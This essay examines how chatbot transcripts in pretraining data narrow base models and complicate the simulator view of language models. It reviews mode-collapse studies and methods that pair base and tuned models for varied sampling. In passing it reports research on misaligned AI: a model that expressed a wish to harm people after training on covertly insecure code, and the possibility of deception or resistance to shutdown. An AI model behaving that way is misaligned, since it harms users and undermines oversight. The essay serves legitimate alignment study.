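Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, so researchers who draw conclusions from a base model's behaviour have to guess how much dialogue data affected it. This matters a good deal in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, because many people in that field think of a base model as a simulator of the authors and characters in its training text.

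### The simulator view

The view takes its name from *Simulators* (2022), an essay that the pseudonymous researcher janus wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture about three months before ChatGPT's release. Earlier writers had debated whether a powerful AI would be an agent pursuing a goal, an oracle answering questions, a genie carrying out orders or a tool. janus argued that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, fitted none of these categories. GPT-3 predicts text, and the characters in the text it generates may have goals, knowledge and opinions.

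janus compared the network to the laws of physics and its characters, which the essay calls simulacra, to things that move according to those laws. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that physics hasn't mastered the course. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is a fact about one character that one prompt set up.

The distinction matters for safety because a base model generates no text during pretraining, so it isn't rewarded for causing outcomes in the world. janus also proposed that a good predictor can simulate agents with any goals, including opposite ones. If so, a dangerous character comes from its prompt and doesn't reveal a goal of the network itself.

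janus doesn't set the argument out as a list, but it depends on three premises:

- Training makes the model match the processes that wrote its text.
- The context selects the character.
- No character is privileged, so the model doesn't favour one of them across all contexts.

Critics of the claim about matching point to web pages that print a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse) followed by the text it came from. The page's author had the text first, but a model has to predict it from the hash, and simulating the author would not help. Defenders reply that the claim is about the text a model produces when sampled, not the computation inside the network. That weaker reading is enough here, since the question is whether a base model's samples still resemble what people would write.

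### What assistant text changes

The premise that a base model matches the processes that wrote its corpus still formally holds when some of that corpus is assistant text. But those processes now include chat models that developers have trained to satisfy human raters and pass tests. janus raised a version of this problem and left open whether a simulator would still differ from a goal-directed agent if an agent optimised for reward had generated all of its training text. No released base model has such a corpus, but in contexts with strong assistant cues, w(c) is close to 1, and nearly all the training text relevant to the prediction may come from optimised assistants. The base model still has no training incentive to influence anything, but the character it imitates in those contexts comes from a process that did reward results.

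janus also thought human text a poor source for a model with a single goal, partly because people's writing records so many conflicting goals. A large collection of chatbot answers records much the same ones over and over.

Context still selects the character, so a page of a sailor's letters should still lead the model to write as a sailor. Narrowing most threatens the premise that no character is privileged. That premise was never literally true, since journalists and forum users wrote far more of the web than sailors did, but no one person wrote more than a tiny fraction of it. A hundred novels of 100,000 words each would come to about 13 million tokens, and the Tülu 3 data in Olmo 3's mid-training mix is more than 80 times that size. If one chatbot, or a few similar ones, wrote most of such a collection, the corpus has an author who is far more prolific than any human and nearly always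 writes in reply to a question.

That would make the assistant the default persona when the context is vague. This privilege is mild, because a user can override it with a longer prompt. The simulator view would be harder to defend if the assistant's habits also appeared when the model was supposed to be writing as someone else.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

Two months after the essay, janus described a model that no longer seemed to be a simulator. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. janus asked both models whether bugs are real. At temperature 1, davinci's answers varied widely. text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves, often assigning a probability above 99 per cent to each successive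 token.

Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the samples stayed close to the usual answer for a short while, then turned into nonsense. janus also rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue. The continuation typically fit the change for a sentence or two, then returned to the usual conclusion, once word for word.

The same thing happened with random numbers. Asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10 to 70 per cent depending on the prompt. It was biased even when the prompt described a fair die.

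*Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that the narrowing depended heavily on the prompt's format. Questions and instructions were very likely to trigger it. A prompt formatted as a Python session produced fairly even random numbers, more even than davinci's, but the same code worked much less well inside a chat. This is what one would expect if context still selected the character and chats selected the narrow one.

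In one case that didn't fit, janus had the model continue a 4chan-style story about a lawyer hired to represent a Google chatbot. The narrator kept walking out just as the story was getting started. Instruction data presumably contained little text like this, so janus concluded that the narrowing could spread to unfamiliar text.

janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. The reasoning was sensible. Next-token training penalises unjustified confidence, whereas reinforcement learning can drive a model towards whichever answer scores best. The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. Then several credible sources told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. janus had by that time discussed the behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and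 nobody had objected.

OpenAI later explained that it had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, using demonstrations written by people and model outputs that human labellers had given the highest rating.

A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and compared it and text-davinci-002 with their actual base model, code-davinci-002. Text-davinci-003 did not show the preference for 97, and across four random-number prompts the base model was not consistently more varied than the other two. The lawyer story also became much weaker evidence. When the researchers gave davinci the start of the story, the narrator or the other character left in six of ten completions, though they sampled at a low temperature of 0.3.

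The researchers claim only that RLHF narrows a model no more than ordinary fine-tuning does. They attribute this to the penalty that RLHF normally includes, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. They accept that heavily over-optimised models become narrow, and they added a note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had since shown worse calibration after RLHF.

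Their measurements of next-token entropy can also miss similarities between whole outputs. A commenter on the post pointed this out, having found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's. OpenAI once over-trained a model to write positive text until every story ended in a wedding party, yet each token before the ending might have been about as unpredictable as in any other story. The later measurements on Olmo 3, which compared whole outputs, do support the main point that supervised fine-tuning can remove a great deal of variety without reinforcement learning.

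Base models learn from dialogue data by next-token training. The same kind of training, when done on selected answers, can narrow a model about as severely as janus thought only RLHF would.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to much smaller values of λ. Going by OpenAI's description, the final training stage for text-davinci-002 used demonstrations and top-rated answers, so λ was close to 1, and selecting only the top-rated answers narrowed p_dialogue further. The episode doesn't show what a smaller share would do, such as the 6 per cent in Olmo 3's mid-training mix.

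It also leaves open where the narrow answers came from. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If RLHF had already narrowed some of those models, fine-tuning may have copied their narrow answers, and a base model could copy them from transcripts in the same way. The follow-up argues against this by pointing out that text-davinci-003 wasn't narrow on the number prompts. That is weak evidence, because text-davinci-003 came out later and can't have been one of the models that supplied the answers.

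janus's observations outlasted the correction, but the explanation did not, and outsiders had no way of checking it against OpenAI's training records. Most base models put researchers in a similar position today. Even Arcee's own documents disagree about whether the finished Trinity base model saw instruction data.

### When the assistant is already in the corpus

The simulator view was about base models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends it to the assistants that developers make from them. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

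The account explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code that users had asked for in good faith, it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on the same answers had no such effect when users explicitly asked for insecure code, because the request makes the flawed code evidence of following instructions rather than of malice.

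Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, also argue that the Assistant draws heavily on human characters. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why people crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Some models express panic or distress at difficult tasks, although nothing in their post-training seems to reward this.

If the pretraining text already contains assistants, the persona selection model still holds, since it includes real AI systems among its personas. But it no longer predicts that post-training has to assemble an assistant out of therapists, teachers and librarians. Post-training can instead select an existing assistant with the right manner and conversational format, which would take the least change to the model. The new assistant would then inherit the old one's traits, including accidental ones. Marks and colleagues expect something similar for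 emotional language. They think that if developers left it alone in post-training, it would mostly mimic what is common in pretraining text, especially the expressions of earlier assistants.

One proposal is to shape the assistant's behaviour deliberately by adding stories about admirable AIs to pretraining or mid-training. Its proponents cite 2026 work by Tice and colleagues, who added more descriptions of bad or good AI behaviour to pretraining data and got worse or better behaviour, respectively, from the post-trained assistant. Text about AI in pretraining data can therefore still affect a model's behaviour after post-training. These results don't show whether transcripts have the same effect as descriptions.

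Chat transcripts in pretraining data also weaken one line of evidence for the simulator view. Marks and colleagues cite studies in which the internal features active in an assistant already exist in the base model, and conclude that post-training reuses characters learned earlier. That conclusion still holds, but it no longer implies that those characters were human, because the base model may have learned the same features from the transcripts.

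One of their experiments comes close to testing whether a character is privileged. In the prompt, a user writes that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, and the text breaks off just before the result. One task is a probability problem of a kind that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and the other is to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model has to predict how the coin landed, which should not depend on anyone's preferences. In this version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the probability problem 88 per cent of the time and with the other side 1 per cent. It consistently favoured the agreeable outcome across 50 variants. Its base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

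The Assistant's preferences influenced the model's prediction about a coin only after post-training. This is reassuring about the base model. Almost any chatbot would rather not poison a water supply, so a base model that favored assistant personas might have shown the same bias. However, this is a single comparison between training stages, and it would be more informative if the share of dialogue in that model's pretraining data were public. The test needs little compute, so someone could repeat it on the Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after mid-training.

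nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, starts from the time before there were any assistants to imitate. When developers first asked a base model to continue a conversation with a helpful AI, the corpus contained no such being. They had to invent it, and in an early attempt they did so with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations. The resulting character was badly underspecified. Instructions and post-training settled how it should treat requests and left most of the rest of it blank. On nostalgebraist's account, writing about these assistants then found its way into later corpora and began to fill the gap. Some of that writing predicts that AI will turn on its makers, which is an unfortunate thing for the next model to learn about its role.

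News stories and fiction often focus on AIs that do something alarming, while dialogue transcripts mostly show assistants doing tasks like fixing spreadsheets and explaining tax forms. Fiction might therefore have less influence on how a model pretrained on many transcripts portrays an AI assistant. The character would be more fully defined, but its details would come from whatever models earlier developers happened to train, and ordinary transcripts give little evidence about how it would behave with more power.

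In a reply to nostalgebraist, the commenter evhub objected that these effects matter little after post-training, guessing that discussion of misaligned AI might shift the odds between a good and a bad persona by a couple of bits and that post-training applies vastly more pressure. Two bits is a factor of four, enough to turn even odds into 80 per cent against 20. If post-training then favoured the other persona by 20 bits, a factor of about a million, the original shift would be negligible. But several characters may fit the post-training examples equally well. Post-training doesn't change the odds between those characters, so the 80 per cent would remain. The objection also doesn't apply to research on base checkpoints, which have had no post-training.

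### An attitude with two possible sources

Suppose a researcher wants to know how people argue about eating meat. They give a base model "Q: Is it wrong to eat meat?" followed by "A:", sample a thousand answers, and find that 58 per cent decline to take a side. They conclude that people are even-handed on the subject.

The conclusion would be sound for a model trained only on human text, to the extent that it fitted that text. But suppose that people answering this question in web text decline to take a side 10 per cent of the time, and chatbots decline 90 per cent of the time. If the context has a 60 per cent chance of being dialogue, the ideal model declines in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 per cent of its answers. The researcher would then overestimate human even-handedness almost sixfold, and 93 per cent of the even-handed answers would be imitations of chatbots. With λ at 5 per cent, the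 context reaches that 60 per cent chance if the prompt is about 29 times more likely in dialogue than in web text, which is a modest ratio for a bare question and answer.

More samples won't reveal the mistake, because the rate could also be 58 per cent if the corpus contained no chatbots and people in it declined that often. If the researcher put the question in a newspaper's letters page, the rate might fall to 10 per cent, but that would prove little because people who write to newspapers are an opinionated group. With an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, it would be better to search it for similar questions and count the answers separately for instruction data, recent web pages and pages from before November 2022.

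Comparison with an older model can also help. davinci was trained on text from before public chatbots, and its answers varied widely when janus asked it whether bugs are real. If a base model from 2026 kept answering that it depends on the individual, human writing alone would be an unlikely explanation, though the two models would differ in many other ways.

Alignment researchers rely on the same inference when they ask where an assistant's trait came from. They usually compare training stages, and if the base model already has the trait, they conclude that post-training didn't create it and that it must come from people. The last step fails when the pretraining data includes chatbot transcripts, because the trait may come from another model's post-training. Suppose one company's post-training makes its chatbot apologise for everything. Users publish their chats, another company's crawler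 collects them, and the second company's base model apologises too. Its researchers would correctly rule out their own post-training but mistakenly attribute the apologies to human manners. They might then choose the wrong remedy, missing that filtering chatbot text out of the corpus could fix the problem.

### Are transcripts part of the written world?

A defender of the simulator view can reply that chatbots now write a good deal of what people read, so a model of text in 2026 would be less accurate if it left them out. On this view, a base model that imitates chatbots is doing what a simulator should. How strong this reply is depends on the research question.

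| Research question | Does the reply suffice? |
|---|---|
| What is the web likely to contain next year? | Yes. Chatbots will write part of it. |
| What material does post-training have to work with? | Yes. Developers start from the model they have, whatever its sources. |
| Which AI characters can the model imitate? | Yes. Transcripts are the best evidence of how AIs talk. |
| How would people answer this survey? | No. Chatbots aren't members of the population. |
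| Would imitating people, and nothing else, produce this trait? | No. The model has imitated something else as well. |
| Did post-training create this trait? | Only for the model at hand. Another model's post-training may have created it earlier. |

Even where the reply suffices, it applies better to some kinds of dialogue data than to others. Chats that users publish are part of the written world because they are on the web, and a crawler collects them in roughly the proportion in which they occur. Developers choose whether to add instruction data in mid-training and how much, so a corpus that includes it reflects one company's plans for its product as well as the written world.

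Of the questions narrowing would affect, the hardest to answer would be which traits come from imitating people alone, and it is one of the most important for safety. If deception or resistance to being switched off appeared in a model that had learned only from human writing, it would probably reappear in any model trained that way, and removing chatbot transcripts wouldn't help. Answering the question requires a base model whose corpus predates public chatbots. Such models, including Pythia, are far weaker than current ones and may be too weak to show the trait. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* noted in 2023 that OpenAI was beginning to withdraw access to code-davinci-002, which had been among the strongest base models the public could sample.

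## Using base models to draw varied samples

Base models are also useful outside research on simulators, because some tasks need many different outputs and post-trained models tend to repeat themselves. Developers sample from models to make synthetic training data, and a new model learns almost nothing from the hundredth near-copy of a maths problem. Researchers simulate survey respondents and chatbot users, who should differ from each other as real people do. Variety also helps when a model attempts one hard problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, at least one of 16 attempts is right 81 per cent of the time. If all 16 attempts are identical, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

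Base models give more varied samples than instruction-tuned models, but they follow instructions less well and their replies are of lower quality. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew ten replies to each of a set of open-ended chat requests from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version. The base model's ten replies had 8.13 different meanings on average, and the tuned model's had 2.58. A reward model, which scores replies roughly as a human rater would, gave them average scores of 1.28 and 7.62. The researchers therefore call the base model 3.15 times as diverse and the tuned one 5.95 times as good. The second ratio means little, because a reward score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the gap the same but reduce the ratio from 5.95 to 1.56.

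### What a narrow distribution costs

Someone collecting different answers pays for narrowing in extra samples. If answer i has probability pᵢ, all n draws miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of distinct answers is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all the answers. With 16 equally likely answers, 16 draws yield about 10.3 distinct ones. If one answer has a probability of 74 per cent and the rest share the remainder equally, as in the most chat-like context of the earlier worked example, 16 draws yield about 4.7.

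Getting 10.3 distinct answers then takes about 55 draws, compared with 16 from the even distribution. Seeing every answer at least once takes about 190 draws on average, compared with 54 from the even distribution. The loss of variety depends heavily on the prompt. In the worked example's neutral context, where the favourite has a probability of only 9.9 per cent, 16 draws still yield 10.2 distinct answers, so a user who can avoid chat-like prompts loses almost no variety.

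### Drafting with the base model

A base model can write a draft for an instruction-tuned model to correct, which is one way to get variety without the poor quality. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *BARE* (short for Base-Refine). The base model receives three examples of the desired text and writes a new one. The tuned model then receives each draft separately, with instructions to keep its idea but make it more realistic and correct. In one case, the base model wrote an ambiguous maths problem and answered it wrongly, and the tuned model clarified the question and fixed the reasoning.

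The researchers mainly used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The base model produced more varied grade-school maths problems than the tuned model, even though it was sampled at a lower temperature. The average cosine similarity between two problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the tuned model. Refining the problems hardly changed their similarity. The base model's emails and newsgroup messages were also more varied. When the models wrote 500 messages and chose the newsgroups themselves, the base model covered 19 of the 20 groups and the tuned model covered 14.

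To see whether the variety was useful, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 generated problems and tested it on 500 questions from GSM8K. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. It scored 21.8% without this fine-tuning.

| Who wrote the first draft | No refinement | Refined by Llama Instruct | Refined by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 17.8 | 25.4 | 30.8 |
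| Llama 3.1 base | 22.5 | 29.8 | 35.8 |

Without refinement, the small model scored 22.5 per cent with base data and 17.8 per cent with instruct data. The gap arose mostly because the instruct data made the model worse. The base data raised its score by less than a point, which is well within the margin of error for 500 questions. Diverse drafts were of little use until another model had corrected them.

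Refinement by Llama Instruct added about 7.5 points whichever model wrote the draft, and using the base model for the draft added 4 to 5 points in every column. If dialogue data had made the base checkpoint as repetitive as its tuned version, most of that 4 to 5 point gain would presumably have disappeared. This estimate is rough, and another passage in the paper gives the score for base drafts refined by Llama Instruct as 32.8.

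The method was not better on every task. When the task was to predict the output of code, the base checkpoint copied phrases from its three examples, and its samples were more alike than the tuned model's (0.468 compared with 0.389). With the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, fine-tuning on the tuned model's own data also helped more on this task than fine-tuning on refined drafts did.

### Switching models between words

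Wang and colleagues combine the two models within a single output. Their method, BACo, decides at each step which model supplies the next token. In its most successful version, the procedure is as follows:

1. Both models compute their probabilities for the next token.
2. If the tuned model's most probable token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model supplies it.
3. Otherwise, the program looks at the base model's highest probability. If it is below a threshold, the base model supplies the token, and if not, the tuned model does.
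4. The program switches models only between words.

Suppose a user asks for a summer destination. When the text reaches the place name, the base model assigns no option a clearly higher probability than the rest, so it chooses the place, while the tuned model handles the sentence structure and layout. Raising the threshold lets the base model choose more of the words, which makes the output more varied. The base model contributes most near the start and less as the text becomes more predictable.

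The researchers varied BACo's adjustable threshold, plotted quality against diversity, and measured the area under the curve. Averaged over many pairs of metrics, the area was 0.403 for BACo, 0.261 for the best earlier method, and 0.186 for the tuned model alone at different temperatures. Four human judges preferred BACo's variety to the tuned model's in 79 per cent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64 per cent on another.

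The choice of models to pair seems to matter more than the rule for switching between them. On NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, switching at random achieved an area of 0.451, close to the best rule's 0.474, although more of its variety was only in wording. Pairing two instruction-tuned models instead reduced the area to 0.014. Pairing a tuned model with its base checkpoint would presumably work almost as badly if dialogue data had made the two very similar.

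With a high threshold, one of the models may end the text too early. A program can detect these short outputs by their length and start again. The method also requires running two models at once and having access to the base model's token probabilities for the threshold rule.

### Letting the tuned model only choose

A tuned model's corrections can bring back the assistant's voice, which may be unwelcome when simulating people. Kang and colleagues therefore propose tandem models, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one without editing it. The tuned model gives each candidate u₁, …, u_N a score s(u, c) for the context c, and the highest-scoring candidate is the output. The researchers wanted to remove replies that stray from the subject or from the speaker's goal, which base models produce in long conversations.

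The tandem's replies on Reddit threads were nearly as varied as a base model's, and their MAUVE scores were nearly identical. For the MultiWOZ bookings, the researchers also compared the order of acts such as requests and thanks. For sequences of three acts, the tandem's divergence from people was 0.280, where 0 means identical. The three larger base checkpoints scored between 0.325 and 0.331, and their post-trained versions between 0.321 and 0.389. Selection therefore seems to have made the simulation more realistic as well as tidier.

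Using a tuned model to choose among a base model's samples could still narrow the output if the tuned model consistently picked certain answers. Suppose the base model gives 16 answers equal probability, and the tuned model always picks a particular one when it is among the candidates. With eight candidates, that answer would be chosen 40 per cent of the time instead of 6 per cent. Rejecting only the bad candidates and choosing at random among the others would avoid this.

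Selection also can't do much to restore replies that have become rare in the base model's output. Any particular reply is at most N times more likely to appear in a pool of N candidates than in a single draw. If dialogue data has reduced a reply's probability to 0.2 per cent, fewer than 2 in 100 pools of eight will contain it, however well the tuned model selects.

Kang and colleagues are also exploring a version for simulating people who know less than the model. The tuned model would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and that estimate would be its probability of accepting a reply that uses the fact.

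### Widening a post-trained model

Users who need good instruction-following can start from the post-trained model and use the base model to loosen it. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call their way of doing this conformative decoding. At each step, top-p sampling with p at 0.95 first selects the tuned model's most probable tokens. The program then scores each remaining token x by

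γ log p_tuned(x) + (1 − γ) log p_base(x)

and converts the scores back into probabilities that sum to one.

Suppose the tuned model continues "time is a" with "river" at 80 per cent, "thief" at 16 and "sea" at 4. The first two cover 96 per cent, so top-p sampling drops "sea" and raises "river" to 83 per cent and "thief" to 17. If the base model gives those two equal probability, combining the models with γ at 0.5 gives 69 and 31 per cent. "Sea" stays at zero, however probable it is under the base model. The paper says a higher γ would increase diversity, but in its formula a higher γ gives more weight to the tuned model, so lowering it would increase diversity.

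The researchers tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on story writing. Diversity for a given prompt rose in four of them, and quality held steady. The exception was Llama 3.1, which had lost the least diversity in post-training. The gains were modest, as expected when the tuned model controls which words are allowed.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary post-training, starting from base checkpoints of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each training text describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's survey answers, poems in a given form or random draws from a bell curve. Only the outputs count toward the loss. The model usually has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can use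 the earlier ones to infer which person or process it is imitating.

On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training set, the Spectrum-Tuned models had a lower loss than their base checkpoints in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. They were the best calibrated of the three versions (base, ordinary instruction-tuned and Spectrum-Tuned) in 9 of 15. On free text, they mostly matched the base checkpoints.

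This comparison is between training stages, but it is relevant to dialogue data in pretraining. Spectrum Tuning uses next-token training on text laid out as descriptions, inputs and outputs. This format looks much like instruction data, yet the training improved calibration. That is consistent with the view that narrow answers harm calibration more than the request-and-reply format does. A developer who wants instructions in a mid-training mix could include many different answers to each instruction.

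### Counting only the good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that researchers should measure diversity only among outputs that meet some standard, because mistakes can inflate a base model's diversity score. They gave Llama models and their post-trained versions 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described the input to a function but let the model decide what the function should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same output on every test.

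By this measure, post-trained models were more diverse than base models. The valid programs from preference-trained models were more repetitive than those from models trained only with SFT, but the preference-trained models still scored higher on diversity because they wrote many more valid programs. This reverses the usual ranking but is consistent with the evidence that post-training narrows a model's outputs.

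How much a base model's variety helps depends on the number of samples. Suppose there are 16 valid answers. A tuned model always gives a valid answer but puts 74 per cent of its probability on one of them, while a base model spreads its valid answers evenly over all 16 but also produces invalid outputs. The table shows how often the base model's outputs must be valid for it to find as many distinct valid answers as the tuned model.

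| Draws | Distinct answers from the tuned model | Validity the base model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 16 | 4.7 | 34% |
| 100 | 13.4 | 29% |

A tuned model usually gives better results when the user draws only a couple of samples. With a hundred samples, a base model can do better even if 70 per cent of them are unusable, provided that the user can filter those out quickly. This is practical for programs, which take almost no time to run, but less so for stories, since reading a hundred bad ones takes an afternoon.

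Sorensen and colleagues define yield as the number of distinct valid outputs among 100 samples. A model with 90 valid outputs, a fifth of them distinct, has a lower yield (18) than a model with 40 valid outputs, four fifths of them distinct (32). Yield is probably the most useful single number for someone generating training data, although the researchers compare outputs by exact wording, so two phrasings of one idea count twice.

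The objection is harder to apply to stories because someone has to decide what counts as good. Shypula and colleagues asked a chat model to score quality and similarity from 0 to 1, then multiplied the two stories' quality scores by their dissimilarity. Two completely different stories with a quality of 0.3 each would score 0.09, while two fairly similar ones with a quality of 0.9 each and a dissimilarity of 0.2 would score 0.16. Weighting quality differently could reverse the order. Judges may also mistake unusual writing for bad writing. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had to identify one generated text among three real ones by picking the worst. On some datasets it did worse than chance, plausibly because it mistook uncommon human texts for generated ones.

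A high quality score can be a fault when the purpose is to simulate people. A curt, confused or irrelevant reply is valid if people write such replies about as often as the model does. The objection therefore applies much more to training data and problem-solving than to simulated respondents. It is also a reason to pair models, because refinement and selection raise the share of usable outputs while keeping most of the base model's variety.

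### Checks before choosing a checkpoint

A user choosing among several base checkpoints can start by checking what the developers disclose about how much instruction data they used, who wrote the answers and how late in training the data came. The user can also check whether the developers released a checkpoint from before mid-training, as Olmo 3's did. These disclosures aren't enough to decide on a checkpoint, since model cards contain mistakes and no one knows how much a given amount of dialogue data narrows a model's output.

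A user can directly test how many distinct valid answers a model produces for the intended task by sampling repeatedly. The user writes each prompt from the task with and without an assistant cue, draws 16 samples of each version at temperature 1 without top-p sampling, and counts the distinct valid answers.

| Result | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Varied with and without the cue | Use the checkpoint |
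| Varied only without the cue | Use it, and keep cues out of the prompts |
| Repetitive both ways | Reword the prompts, then try another checkpoint |

This test needs far fewer prompts than the controlled experiment described earlier, because a user cares only about large differences. The same formula, with the same assumed standard deviation of 0.08, gives about 14 prompts to detect a difference of 0.06 in mean pairwise distance. The result shows whether the checkpoint suits the task, but doesn't explain any lack of variety in its output.

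Samples can be varied and still unlike anything people write, so it is also worth measuring the model's loss on human text of the kind wanted. The text should not be in the training data, which in practice means it should be unpublished or written after the model's cutoff. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens lets the user compare checkpoints from different families. Average loss hides narrowing at the start of a reply, so the user should place each human text after the exact prompt planned for sampling and check the loss on the first few dozen tokens separately.

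Several human answers to the same prompt are better still, because they show how varied the samples should be. Peeperkorn and colleagues found 53 story prompts on Reddit with at least 50 human stories each, collected before language models were in wide use. They measured recall, the share of human stories that fall within the region of meanings covered by the model's stories. Base models had higher recall than tuned ones, but the human stories are old and public, so they may well have been in the training data.

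### Prompts without an assistant cue

The safest prompt for a base model looks like the beginning of a document that people wrote for other people. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the base models a writing prompt, followed by the words "The story is as follows:" and the first 20 tokens of a human-written story. Without such an opening, the models often repeated themselves or wrote something other than a story. Each of the 50 samples had a different opening, so some of the variety came from the openings.

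The table applies the same idea to other tasks.

| Purpose | Prompt that resembles a chat | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | An instruction to write a story about a lighthouse | A magazine's name, a title, an author and half a sentence |
| Opinions | A bare question followed by the label "Assistant" | A forum thread with usernames and two earlier replies |
| Conversations | Turns labelled "User" and "Assistant" | Turns labelled with two people's names |
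| Maths problems | A request for ten new problems | Three numbered problems, then the number 4 |

Nobody appears to have compared these forms systematically on base checkpoints. The evidence for them is indirect. Metaphors converged after a four-word cue, and chat templates made the output of tuned models less varied. Each form also has its own bias. Forum posters are not representative of the public, and naming a magazine may steer the samples toward its house style.

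Examples in a prompt are a particular risk because a base model may copy them, as it did on Zhu and colleagues' coding task. Changing the examples between draws should help, but it isn't reliable. When Zhu and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, the average similarity between emails fell from 0.574 to 0.511, but that between maths problems rose from 0.427 to 0.463.
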